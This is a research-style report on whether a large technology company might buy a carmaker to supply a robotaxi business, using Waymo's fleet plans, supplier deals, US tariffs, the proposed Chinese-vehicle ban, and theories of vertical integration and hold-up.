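# Would a technology company buy a carmaker to expand a self-driving business?

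## How self-driving companies get their cars

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. As of late 2026, several companies run robotaxis in American cities. The leader is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, as DiMauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026).

Waymo develops the sensors, computers and software that replace the human driver, and it gets its cars from carmakers. Its parent company, Alphabet, could afford to buy a carmaker outright, and so could Amazon, Apple or Nvidia. So far, the technology companies in this business have ordered vehicles from carmakers, formed partnerships with them and, in Amazon's case, built their own vehicles.

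### What would count as buying a carmaker

An acquisition counts here if a large technology company takes majority control of a carmaker that mass-produces vehicles, mainly to supply or expand a self-driving business. A technology company is a firm that isn't already a carmaker and whose main business is software, online services, chips or, for SpaceX, rockets and satellites. Majority control means more than half the votes, which is enough to appoint the board and decide who gets the cars. The carmaker can be small. Lucid, an American maker of luxury electric cars, would qualify because it mass-produces cars and sells them to the public.

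Amazon's 2020 purchase of Zoox does not count as buying a carmaker. If it did, the answer to this report's question would already be yes. Zoox was then a six-year-old start-up designing a robotaxi from scratch, and Amazon agreed to pay more than $1.2 billion for it, according to Tech Brew's *Amazon Agrees to Acquire Zoox and Waymo Unveils New Alliance with Volvo*. Amazon got engineers, a design and an unfinished driving system, but no production line making cars in volume.

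A minority stake, a shareholding too small to control the company, also falls short of a purchase. Uber, the ride-hailing company, has invested in both firms preparing one of its robotaxis, as IndustryWeek reported in *Uber, Lucid and Nuro Team Up on Robotaxis* (2025). Such a shareholder may have some influence, perhaps a board seat, but the carmaker's management still decides how many cars to build and for whom. A supply order gives the customer even less say, however large it is. When a carmaker buys a self-driving developer, as General Motors did with Cruise in 2016, the buyer already has factories and needs software, which is the reverse of a technology company buying a carmaker.

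The word "mainly" makes the definition hard to apply, because a technology company might want a carmaker for its batteries or robotics and use only some of the cars as robotaxis. Outsiders can't know the buyer's motives, so a forecaster would have to rely on what the buyer tells its shareholders and where the first few years of production go. This could matter soon. Board committees at SpaceX and Tesla are reviewing a possible combination, though in late October their filings gave no valuation or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Review Combination With Deal Terms Still Undisclosed* (2026). If SpaceX gained control of Tesla, the deal would meet every part of the definition except, possibly, the purpose.

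### How a robotaxi comes together

A self-driving taxi service involves five jobs: building the base vehicle (the car as the manufacturer delivers it, before the driving system is installed), developing the driving system, installing it in the vehicle, certifying the result, and running the fleet. Waymo's newest model, the Ojai, is an example of how these jobs can be split among different companies.

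Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese group Geely, builds the base vehicle for Waymo's Ojai in Ningbo and ships it to Mesa, Arizona. The Ojai was designed from the start as a robotaxi. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) describes its low step, flat floor and doors that open like a lift's. So a company can get a car designed around its passengers without owning a carmaker, but it may have to wait. Waymo and Zeekr announced their partnership in 2021, and the first members of the public were due to ride in the car only in mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026).

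The driving system on the Ojai has 13 cameras, six radar units and four lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light), by EVwire's count. This hardware used to be the expensive part. Waymo now expects it to cost less than $20,000 a car, while the base vehicle reportedly costs about $38,000, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*. American tariffs roughly double the price of the base vehicle, to about $78,000 by an estimate in Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown*. Even without the tariff, the base vehicle costs more than the driving hardware. The software took years of development, but each additional copy costs almost nothing. Morgan Stanley estimates that the finished Ojai costs about $125,000, which is more than the vehicle, tariff and hardware combined. The difference may be fitting, testing and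 freight, or the estimates may be inconsistent.

Workers install Waymo's driving system at a plant in Mesa that Waymo runs with Magna, a contract manufacturer that builds or equips vehicles designed and sold by other companies. Waymo calls the plant a factory, though the cars arrive already built. After installation, each car goes through validation and commissioning, the checks that clear it to carry riders. Cars for the Phoenix fleet drive themselves out of the building and can pick up a first passenger less than 30 minutes later, according to Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025). Cars for other cities go to a local depot and can start work within hours of arriving.

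Waymo has a legal reason for doing this step in Arizona. A Commerce Department rule restricts Chinese software and hardware in connected vehicles. According to Axios, Waymo says the Ojai complies because Zeekr supplies only the basic car and Waymo installs the driving and communications technology itself. Where no such rule applies, the carmaker can install the technology in its own plant. Waymo (2026) announced in October that Toyota will build the base vehicle and install Waymo's hardware at a single plant in Toyota City, with testing in Japan to start in 2027.

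Certification has two layers, and different companies can be responsible for them. In the United States, a manufacturer certifies its own vehicles against federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and enforces these standards, which it designed for cars with a driver in the front seat. Early concepts of the Ojai had no steering wheel, but the production car has one because current rules require it. Zoox left out the wheel and pedals, so it needed an exemption. It got one in July 2026 for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years, as Inland News Today reported in *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). By then NHTSA had proposed dropping the requirement for manual controls in driverless cars. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no wheel or pedals either, and regulators were still reviewing its compliance in October, according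 to Potter in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*.

States also have a say in whether a car can operate without a driver. California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Nuro, a developer of driving systems, a permit to test Lucid's Gravity SUV with nobody at the wheel in two counties at up to 45 miles an hour, Electrek reported. The permit went to Nuro, not to Lucid, which built the car. A technology company that bought a carmaker would therefore take on vehicle certification as new work, but its self-driving unit already has to deal with driverless permits.

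A self-driving service also needs someone to own, charge, clean and repair the cars and match them with riders. Waymo runs its own service through its own app. Lucid (2025) announced that Uber or outside fleet partners will own and operate the vehicles in the Lucid programme, and that riders will book them only through Uber.

| Job | Waymo (Ojai) | Uber's partners (Lucid Gravity) | Zoox | Tesla (Cybercab) |
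|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base vehicle | Zeekr | Lucid | Zoox | Tesla |
| Driving system | Waymo | Nuro, on an Nvidia computer | Zoox | Tesla |
| Fitting | Waymo and Magna, in Arizona | Lucid, on its assembly line | Zoox | Tesla |
| US vehicle standards | Has a steering wheel to comply | Has ordinary controls | Federal exemption | Under review in October 2026 |
| Fleet operation | Waymo | Uber or its fleet partners | Zoox | Tesla |

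Zoox and Tesla each do everything under one owner, including making the cars, so neither has an obvious need to buy a carmaker. The case for a purchase therefore depends on companies like Waymo and Uber, which get their cars from other firms.

### Five ways to obtain vehicles

The simplest way to get cars is to order them from a carmaker. The carmaker keeps its factory, design staff and business risk, and the self-driving company pays for the cars it receives. Waymo has mostly done this, ordering Chrysler minivans, then Jaguars and now Zeekrs. It is also testing a Hyundai model.

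A company can also order cars from a carmaker and buy a minority stake in it, as Uber did with Lucid. The money helps the carmaker get through development, and the company gains if the carmaker prospers, but it doesn't control the carmaker.

Hiring a contract manufacturer suits a company that has its own design to build or needs work done on another company's vehicles. Magna works on other companies' vehicles for Waymo in Arizona. In Graz, Austria, it built the I-Pace for Jaguar, the electric SUV that makes up most of Waymo's older fleet. A company that has its own design built this way avoids running a plant, but it must supply a finished, certifiable design, and producing one is a large part of what a carmaker does.

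Building in-house means that the self-driving company designs the vehicle and runs the production line, in either a new plant or an idle one it takes over. Buying an empty factory counts as building in-house, not as buying a carmaker, because the factory comes with no models, certification staff or customers. Zoox started with software and took this route. Tesla was already a carmaker when it developed a driving system, and in October all the Cybercabs it made were going into its own robotaxi fleet.

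The remaining way is to buy a carmaker. The buyer gets working plants, engineers who have taken cars through certification, and contracts with hundreds of parts suppliers. It also takes on the rest of the company, including its brands, dealers, warranty claims, pensions, debts, and a business selling cars to people who have no interest in robotaxis.

Companies mix these methods. Waymo orders cars from Zeekr and has Magna fit them out, and it could also buy a stake in a supplier without disturbing either arrangement. A board considering buying a carmaker would have to compare the purchase with the best combination of the other four methods, which is a harder test than whether the company needs cars.

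### Who might buy

Alphabet, which owns Waymo, is the natural first candidate to buy a carmaker. Waymo operates in 15 US cities and has announced plans for London, Tokyo, Singapore and Canada (Collins, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, 2026). Outside carmakers originally built every car in its fleet.

Uber also relies on partners for its cars, but it has less control over the technology because partners supply the driving system too. Uber supplies the customers. The Lucid and Nuro robotaxi began tests in the San Francisco Bay Area with the driver's seat empty on November 24, 2026, and the partners expect to open it to the public in the first quarter of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). Electrek reports a planned fleet of at least 35,000.

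Amazon owns Zoox, which has offered free driverless rides in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas. This summer, Zoox became the first company with US approval to charge for rides in a vehicle without human controls. (Claims Journal, *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls*, 2026)

Nvidia sells parts of the driving system to other companies. Nuro's software, for instance, runs on Nvidia's Drive AGX Thor computer, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*. If Nvidia bought a carmaker, it would start competing with its own customers, a problem Alphabet has to a much smaller degree.

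Apple has the money to buy a carmaker but little or no self-driving business, having abandoned its car project in 2024. SpaceX has no robotaxis, but it is a candidate because Elon Musk, who runs both SpaceX and Tesla, has said the two companies are weighing a merger (Gerut, *Elon Musk says Tesla and SpaceX are weighing a $3.5 trillion merger*, 2026).

Among the large Chinese technology companies, Baidu has the clearest interest, since it developed its own driving system and built its Apollo Go robotaxi service around it. Huawei sells driving systems and other technology to Chinese carmakers and has long said it will not build cars itself. Alibaba and Tencent have mainly invested in the field and supplied cloud computing and maps. Xiaomi, the phone maker, already designs and mass-produces electric cars under its own name, so an acquisition by Xiaomi would be one carmaker buying another.

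## How many cars a robotaxi fleet needs and who can supply them

Of the possible buyers, Waymo has the largest expansion under way, and enough of its plans are public to estimate how many cars it needs. An established carmaker makes hundreds of thousands or millions of cars a year, so a company that needs a few thousand would have to find customers for the rest.

### Fleet arithmetic

A fleet operator buys cars to make the fleet bigger and to replace the ones that wear out. If the fleet has N cars, grows by a fraction g over the year, and each car lasts L years, the operator needs about

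gN + N/L

new cars that year. The first term is growth and the second is replacement. The second term assumes an even mix of ages, so that one car in every L retires each year.

Nobody outside the industry knows L, the number of years a robotaxi lasts. Private cars in the United States often last more than 12 years, but they are parked most of the time, while a robotaxi runs all day and much of the night. Five years is a reasonable working assumption for L.

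Waymo has about 4,000 cars and reportedly plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). It would therefore start 2027 with 8,000 cars (N) and grow its fleet by 150% that year (g = 1.5), which would require 12,000 new cars. If cars last five years, Waymo would need another 1,600 as replacements, for a total of 13,600.

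That total is probably a little high, because most of Waymo's cars will be nearly new. The number of cars an operator retires this year depends on how many it bought L years ago, and a fast-growing company bought very few then. If purchases double every year and cars last five years, the operator retires one car for every 32 it buys. Waymo therefore needs between 12,000 and 13,600 cars in 2027, unless it scraps its older ones early.

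A large assembly plant makes 200,000 to 300,000 cars a year. Hyundai designed its Metaplant in Georgia to make 300,000 a year and has announced an expansion to 500,000.

| Fleet | Cars for growth | Replacements | Purchases in the year | Share of a 300,000-car plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo in 2027 | 12,000 | 1,600 | 13,600 | 5% |
| One million cars, steady | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 67% |
| One million cars, growing 20% a year | 200,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 133% |

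The cars in Waymo's plan for 2027 would take up about a twentieth of one plant's capacity. Toyota, which makes around ten million vehicles a year, builds that many in less than a day. The order would be large only for a very small carmaker such as Lucid, which made fewer than 20,000 cars in 2025.

A fleet of one million cars would keep most of a plant busy indefinitely. It would need 250,000 replacements a year if each car lasted four years, and 125,000 if each lasted eight.

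If Waymo reached 20,000 cars at the end of 2027 and then doubled its fleet every year, it would pass a million in 2033. Early in 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week with about 2,500 cars, according to Electrek's *Hyundai is reportedly looking to supply Waymo with 50,000 IONIQ 5*. That is about 160 rides per car per week. At that rate, a million cars would give more than eight billion rides a year. Uber's worldwide total, including deliveries, was a little over 13 billion trips in 2025.

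Whether a company should own a plant depends partly on how its fleet grows to a million cars. A company that buys 200,000 cars a year reaches a million after five years, just as its first cars wear out, and the same plant can then build the replacements. A company that doubles its fleet every year needs 640,000 cars for growth alone in the year it passes a million. Once growth stops, it needs fewer than half as many cars a year. If it had bought enough factories for the peak, it would then have to sell cars to the public or close plants, whereas an operator that orders from several carmakers could order fewer cars.

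### Waymo's suppliers

Jaguar stopped making the I-Pace, Waymo's main car until now, in December 2024, as Herger notes in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026). Jaguar was clearing out its whole range before a relaunch, and Waymo's needs had little to do with the decision. Waymo has kept adding I-Paces since then, but only ones that Jaguar had already built. It now has roughly 3,700, based on the size of its fleet at the end of the summer and the few Ojais then in service. If they last five years from the date of manufacture, the last will be gone by the end of 2029. This is an ordinary risk of buying from a carmaker, which may drop a model that one customer depends on because the model doesn't sell to anyone else.

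The replacement is Zeekr's Ojai. Waymo had imported more than 3,200 by August 2026, more than 2,600 of them that year, according to Carscoops' *Google's Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), citing Forbes. MoffettNathanson, a research firm that tracks shipping data, expects 5,000 by the end of the year, Axios reported, and Herger gives 5,100. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) notes that Zeekr spent several years designing the vehicle specifically for Waymo. No other company can supply it, so Waymo is somewhat exposed to hold-up, in which a supplier uses its customer's dependence to get better terms.

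So far, though, Zeekr has delivered cars faster than Waymo has put them into service. In early August, Waymo said "more than 100" Ojais were in service. Later that month the number was about 300, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026), so about nine in ten of the imported cars weren't carrying passengers. More than 500 were visible at Waymo and Magna's plant in Mesa, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo imports more than 3,200 Zeekr-built Ojai robo-taxis*.

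The most likely explanation for the surplus is that the work after delivery limits growth: fitting the driving system, testing the car and preparing a city for it. Another possible reason is that Congress may soon ban these imports, which would give a company good reason to bring in cars early and store them. Both could be true, and we can't tell from the parked cars which matters more.

Waymo plans to grow from 4,000 cars in mid-October to 8,000 on December 31, which would mean putting about 380 more cars into service each week. Its fleet had already passed 4,000 at the start of September, so it seems to have grown by a few hundred at most over the following seven weeks, though these figures are all rounded. Enough cars are available to meet the target, with 3,700 I-Paces and 5,100 Ojais for a total of 8,800, but Waymo has to fit out and deploy nearly all of them in time.

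A rate of 380 cars a week is about 20,000 a year. That is within Waymo's ambitions for Mesa, where a spokesperson said the company is working towards tens of thousands of vehicles annually, according to *Here Comes Ojai, Waymo's New Chinese-Made Robotaxi* (2026). If Mesa reaches that rate, it could produce more than the 12,000 cars that Waymo's growth requires in 2027. The fleet also needs teleoperators, the remote staff who help cars out of situations they can't handle, as Stumpf (2026) notes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, but buying a carmaker wouldn't provide them.

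Waymo's third car, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, matters most to the question of buying a carmaker, because Hyundai builds it in Georgia. The two companies announced a multi-year partnership in October 2024. Early this year the trade publication Gasgoo reported talks about 50,000 cars by 2028, which would be worth about $2.5 billion, or $50,000 a car. Electrek said it could be one of the largest supply deals in the history of self-driving.

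As far as is publicly known, Waymo and Hyundai are still only in talks about the 50,000 cars. In September, Axios described the Ioniq 5 robotaxi as in testing, and in October Herger wrote that very few had appeared on the roads. The 50,000 figure is better treated as an indication of what Hyundai could supply than as a count of cars Waymo has secured.

Waymo's newest arrangement is with Toyota, for an electric SUV called the bZ4X. After the tests in Japan, Waymo plans to take the car to Britain and other markets over the following years. The deal does little for the American fleet in 2027, but it shows that a carmaker will fit the self-driving equipment as well as build the car. That would ease what seems to be the slowest part of the process. Waymo got this through a partnership, without buying any of Toyota.

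### What each car costs

The Ojai's $38,000 base price comes from import declarations and is close to the $39,000 that the same vehicle sells for in China. Carscoops puts the tariff added to that price at 127.5%, while CleanTechnica and AutoTechInsight put it at 102.5%, even though two of the three cite the same Forbes report.

The two figures differ by exactly 25 percentage points, and the lower one seems to leave out the newest duty. The United States charges an ordinary duty of 2.5% on imported cars and a further 100% on electric cars from China, which makes 102.5%. In April 2025 it added a 25% duty on imported cars in general, bringing the total to 127.5%. The higher figure is probably right for nearly all of Waymo's imports, since most of them arrived in 2026.

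Estimates of the driving hardware's cost also differ, from about $20,000 to $25,000. The table combines the low estimates in one column and the high ones in another, and adds the Ioniq 5 at its reported price.

| | Ojai, low estimate | Ojai, high estimate | Ioniq 5 from Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base vehicle | $38,000 | $38,000 | $50,000 |
| Tariff | $38,950 (102.5%) | $48,450 (127.5%) | None |
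| Driving hardware | $20,000 | $25,000 | $20,000–25,000 |
| Total | $96,950 | $111,450 | $70,000–75,000 |

Herger reports a range of $98,000 to $115,000 for the Ojai, which is consistent with these totals. Morgan Stanley's figure of $125,000 is still higher. The table excludes the cost of fitting, testing and freight for both cars.

By any of these figures, the Ojai costs less than the I-Pace robotaxi, which Carscoops puts at more than $200,000. That estimate is also uncertain, since SelfDrivingCars360, a less established source, gives a little over $120,000. The same source gives about $30,000 for the vehicles Baidu bought for its service in Wuhan. If the Baidu figure is roughly right, Waymo pays several times as much per car as Baidu, and the tariff alone is more than Baidu pays for a whole car.

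The Ojai would be the cheapest car available to Waymo without a tariff, but the tariff makes the Ioniq 5 about $27,000 to $36,000 cheaper as a base vehicle. On 12,000 cars, that would save Waymo $320 million to $440 million in a year. This gives Waymo a financial reason to switch to an American-built car even if Congress does nothing. Waymo still imports Ojais, which suggests that the Ioniq 5 isn't ready or that Waymo values a vehicle designed for passengers enough to pay the difference.

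Money isn't limiting the size of Waymo's fleet. In October Waymo borrowed $5 billion from lenders including PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street, Claims Journal reported, and it had raised $16 billion from investors earlier in the year. Even at Morgan Stanley's figure of $125,000 per car, the 16,000 cars needed to expand the fleet from 4,000 to 20,000 would cost $2 billion, less than half of the loan.

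### The connected-vehicle rule and the bill to tighten it

Waymo's supply of Ojais depends on a distinction in federal rules between a car and the electronics inside it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule restricting technology linked to China or Russia in connected vehicles, which are cars that exchange data with the outside world. The software restrictions start with model year 2027 and most of the hardware restrictions with model year 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026).

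The rule is aimed at the parts through which someone could spy on a car or control it remotely. These are mainly the communications equipment, such as the cellular modem, and the software that drives the car. Motors, seats and body panels don't raise the same concern, so Zeekr supplies only a bare vehicle, which some in the trade call a glider. It becomes a connected vehicle only after it enters the country, when Waymo adds its own American-made systems.

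This is Waymo's own reading of the rule. The Bureau has published no opinion on the arrangement, according to FutureSearch, a service that publishes machine-written forecasts. According to the same forecast, the Commerce Department refused in June to let Polestar, another brand associated with Geely, sell model-year 2027 cars. Polestar sells finished, connected cars to the public, so the refusal doesn't directly threaten the Ojai, but the department is evidently willing to act against companies related to Zeekr.

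The Connected Vehicle Security Act would remove the distinction between a car and its electronics. Senators Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it as S. 4429 in April 2026, and an identical House bill followed in May, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* (2026). The latest House version would ban the manufacture, import or sale of vehicles mainly designed or made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, starting on January 1, 2027. Zeekr makes the Ojai in Ningbo, so the ban would cover it even if it ran American software. FutureSearch reports that the Senate committee's version also covered vehicles altered to get around the law. That clause could apply to a glider.

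The penalties would make continued imports very risky. A company that broke the ban would pay $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. Five times the value of one Ojai is $190,000, so the $1.5 million minimum would apply even to a single car. The ban would last 15 years, and the Commerce secretary could extend it five years at a time.

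In July Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that the bill needed substantial revision to become law, as Li reported in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (2026). The committee approved it, but Senator Rand Paul then blocked a fast-track vote. He objected to a clause limiting Chinese ownership of a carmaker to 15%, which could have affected Mercedes-Benz. Chinese investors hold nearly 20% of that company, according to Meroauto's *US automakers seek Chinese vehicle ban even as Waymo deploys Zeekr Robotaxis*.

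At the time, supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always passes. On December 3 the sponsors from both chambers announced that they had agreed on the text (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles*, 2026). The House may now vote on it directly, as a separate bill, H.R. 8730, in the week of December 7.

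The House plans to vote on the bill under an expedited procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, which many observers expect it to get (Stumpf, *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*). The Senate would still have to pass it before the session ends on January 3, and President Trump, who has invited Chinese carmakers to build in America, would have to sign it. Before the December agreement, FutureSearch put the chance of new federal restrictions on Ojai imports by the end of June 2027 at 33%. The agreement should raise that chance considerably, perhaps above 50%.

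The ban's effect on Waymo depends a lot on the exceptions. According to FutureSearch, the Senate committee's text allowed a delay for established commercial fleets, and Waymo would want something similar in the final law. The company has told Axios that it supports the bill's broader aims and intends to comply. If the ban takes effect, Waymo could send future Zeekrs to its overseas markets, where American import law doesn't apply.

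### Whether Waymo needs an American carmaker

Waymo's uncertain supply of cars is the strongest supply argument for buying a carmaker. Jaguar has stopped making the model used in Waymo's first large fleet, Congress may ban the second model within weeks, and the third depends on an order that neither side has confirmed. If imports stopped on January 1, Waymo would have about 8,800 cars, counting every I-Pace and every Ojai in the country. It would need 11,200 more by the end of 2027 to reach its target, and it has no publicly confirmed American source for them. A company that owned an American carmaker could decide which model to keep in production. It would also be much less exposed to changes in trade policy, but some exposure would remain because American factories use imported parts, and from 2030 the House bill would restrict Chinese modems, Wi-Fi units and some battery electronics.

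Hyundai's Georgia plant undercuts much of this argument. The 11,200 cars are less than 4% of the plant's designed capacity. Hyundai also has reason to want the business. An order for 50,000 Ioniq 5s would roughly match the 47,000 or so that Americans bought in 2025, and the end of the federal tax credit has made electric cars harder to sell. When the partnership began, Hyundai's José Muñoz said the Georgia team was "ready to allocate a significant number of vehicles" to Waymo.

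Buying a carmaker would also be a slow way to fill a gap in 2027. Waymo and Hyundai began working together in October 2024, and two years later their car was still in testing. If a newly acquired carmaker's model took as long, its first robotaxis would arrive around 2029. Waymo could shorten the wait by starting the engineering before the purchase closed, but it would do that work under an ordinary supply agreement, so the time saved would not come from the purchase.

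Relying on Hyundai, Waymo's most promising American supplier, carries a risk because Hyundai also controls a competitor, Motional, which develops robotaxis using the same Ioniq 5. This hardly matters at a few thousand cars a year, because the plant has room for both. It would matter more if both services grew to hundreds of thousands of cars and Hyundai had to choose which to supply first.

Waymo could reduce that risk by adding another American supplier. Moreno has publicly urged it to switch to cars built in Detroit, and Ford may be receptive. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, ended talks with Tesla about licensing its driving system and said that Waymo's approach "made more sense", according to Electrek. Ordering cars from Ford would satisfy the senator just as well as buying a carmaker would.

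Waymo's supply problem for the next few years is timing. A single factory could easily build as many cars as it needs, but its partners may not have a suitable American-built model ready soon enough. If Hyundai signs the order, supply would give Waymo's parent company little reason to buy a carmaker until the fleet approaches a million cars. If the talks fail just as a ban takes effect, Waymo would have to slow its American expansion while it prepared another model, and its parent would have a much better reason to consider owning a carmaker.

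## When to own a supplier, sign a contract or take a minority stake

A company in Waymo's position can order its cars, buy a small share of the carmaker or buy the whole carmaker. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1930s. Much of their debate has been about one deal, General Motors' takeover of a company that made car bodies.

### Why companies make some things and buy others

The British economist Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why companies exist. In principle, a business could contract out each task separately and let market prices coordinate the work. Coase answered that using a market costs money, because someone has to find out the prices, negotiate each contract and argue over any problems. Inside a firm, a manager can tell an employee what to do next without any of that.

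Managing activities within a firm also costs money. As a firm takes on more activities, its managers know less about each one and make more mistakes. Coase concluded that a firm will grow until handling one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

*Coase's theory of the firm*, a later introduction to his work, says that market costs are low for standardised goods. An ordinary Hyundai Ioniq 5 is one such good and has a published price. The version planned for Waymo has backup hardware and powered doors, so the two companies must also agree on a specification, testing and who pays for changes. A contract can still cover these, but it takes more work and leaves more to argue about.

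### How hold-up works

Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, thought the trouble with contracts came mainly from investments that lose most of their value outside one business relationship. A customer can choose among several suppliers before it signs, but once it has spent heavily on adapting to one of them, it is in effect dealing with a monopolist. No contract covers every event that might force the two sides to renegotiate, and the side that has invested is in a weaker position when they do.

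Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, showed how to measure the part of the income from an investment that the other side can take once the money is spent. They called it the appropriable quasi-rent. In their example, a printer rents a press to a publisher for $5,500 a day and spends $1,500 a day running it. Selling the press for use elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day, so with no other customer, the printer would accept anything above $2,500. But a second publisher would pay $3,500. The appropriable quasi-rent is therefore $2,000 a day, the most the first publisher can cut the price before the printer switches.

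They expected both contracts and ownership to become more expensive as investments become more specialised, with the cost of contracts rising faster. If so, companies would tend to buy the suppliers of their most specialised inputs and sign contracts for the rest.

### A robotaxi example

Suppose a developer's driving system fits only one base vehicle, and the developer plans to buy 20,000 of these cars at $50,000 each. Over its life, each car will bring in $90,000 after the cost of the driving hardware and running the service. Subtracting the purchase price leaves $40,000 a car, or $800 million in all. But the developer must first spend $600 million fitting its system to the car: designing the sensor mounts, connecting the computers to the brakes and steering, tuning the software to the way the car handles, and testing the result. It expects a profit of $200 million. These numbers are invented,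 but the reasoning doesn't depend on them.

Once the developer has spent the $600 million, the carmaker asks for a higher price. Perhaps it says that its costs have risen, or that it needs the production line for another model. The developer can't get its money back, so it compares only the costs still to come. Adapting to another carmaker's $50,000 car would cost another $600 million, or $30,000 for each of the 20,000 cars. The developer would rather pay the first carmaker anything up to $80,000 than switch. In general, the highest price the carmaker can get is

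p + S/n

where p is the price of a comparable car elsewhere, S is the cost of switching and n is the number of cars still to buy. The price also can't exceed what a car is worth to the developer, here $90,000.

If the two sides split the difference between $50,000 and $80,000, the price is $65,000. The developer pays $300 million more than it planned, and its $200 million profit becomes a $100 million loss. A developer that expects this won't make the investment. The carmaker then loses the order, so both sides have a reason to look for an arrangement that prevents hold-up.

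One remedy is to make the driving system easier to move between vehicles, so that adapting it to another car costs, say, $60 million instead of $600 million.

| | System that fits one vehicle | System that moves between vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching | $600 million | $60 million |
| Cost of switching per car | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Highest price the carmaker can get | $80,000 | $53,000 |
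| Price if they split the difference | $65,000 | $51,500 |
| Developer's extra cost on 20,000 cars | $300 million | $30 million |

The loss falls by nine-tenths without the developer buying anything. But the table leaves out the time it takes to switch. If a year's wait cost the developer $8,000 in lost profit per car, switching would cost $160 million more. The carmaker could then ask for up to $61,000 a car even with the more adaptable system, and splitting the difference would cost the developer $110 million. To get the full benefit, a developer needs a second car approved and ready before the switch. Waymo has moved its system between several vehicles, but its slow progress with Hyundai shows that another car can take years to prepare.

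Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, reports Coase's view that concern for future business usually restrains companies from taking advantage of each other. In the example, a carmaker that earned $5,000 on each car would have to sell 60,000 more cars to match the $300 million it could extract now. If it expected to sell the developer more than that, and to lose those sales if it raised the price, it would do better to keep to the original price. With the more adaptable system, the threshold would be 6,000 cars. This restraint is strongest while a robotaxi fleet is growing quickly and weakens when growth stops, because the carmaker then has fewer future sales to lose.

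Hold-up can also work in the other direction. A carmaker that designs a vehicle for one robotaxi company, as Zeekr did for Waymo, can't easily use that investment elsewhere. Waymo could threaten to order fewer cars unless Zeekr cut the price. If both sides are exposed, each has a reason not to exploit the other, a situation Williamson compared to an exchange of hostages.

### What ownership changes

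A company that buys its supplier still has to deal with the people who work there, and they can be as difficult as an outside supplier. In the 1980s, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart therefore asked what ownership adds to a contract. They argued that the owner of a factory decides anything about its use that contracts don't cover. This strengthens the owner's bargaining position and weakens the other side's, and both sides consider this when deciding how much to invest.

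Suppose the developer could spend $60 million on software that makes better use of one car model and saves $100 million. If the carmaker could claim half the saving when they next negotiate, the developer would keep only $50 million, so it wouldn't make the investment. If the developer owned the carmaker, it would keep the whole $100 million and go ahead.

But the carmaker's managers have ideas too. They might know how to save $100 million in the cost of making the car by spending $60 million on the production line. While they run an independent company, they can use the new method for other customers and keep most of the saving. After a purchase, the new owner can take all of it, so the managers have less reason to try. Grossman and Hart concluded that one firm should buy another only if control improves the buyer's work by more than the loss of control harms the seller's.

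For most robotaxi companies, this seems to count against a purchase. A developer's largest investment is its software, which it already owns and can use in another vehicle. Owning a carmaker would strengthen its incentive only for work specific to one car. The purchase would also discourage the carmaker's managers from investing in cheaper parts and a faster production line. The buyer could offer them bonuses for savings, but it would have to judge which savings came from good management, and the managers would know more about this than the buyer.

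The balance would be different if the developer constantly redesigned the vehicle along with its driving system. Much of the developer's work would then be useless without the right to change the car.

### General Motors and Fisher Body

Economists have long used Fisher Body, which made car bodies in Detroit, to teach hold-up. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. Fisher needed this promise because it was about to spend heavily on equipment for General Motors' models. According to Klein and colleagues (1978), demand for closed cars then grew much faster than either company had expected, and the contract let Fisher raise its profit by raising its costs. Fisher therefore used too much labour and refused to build plants next to General Motors' own. General Motors bought the company in 1926 to stop this.

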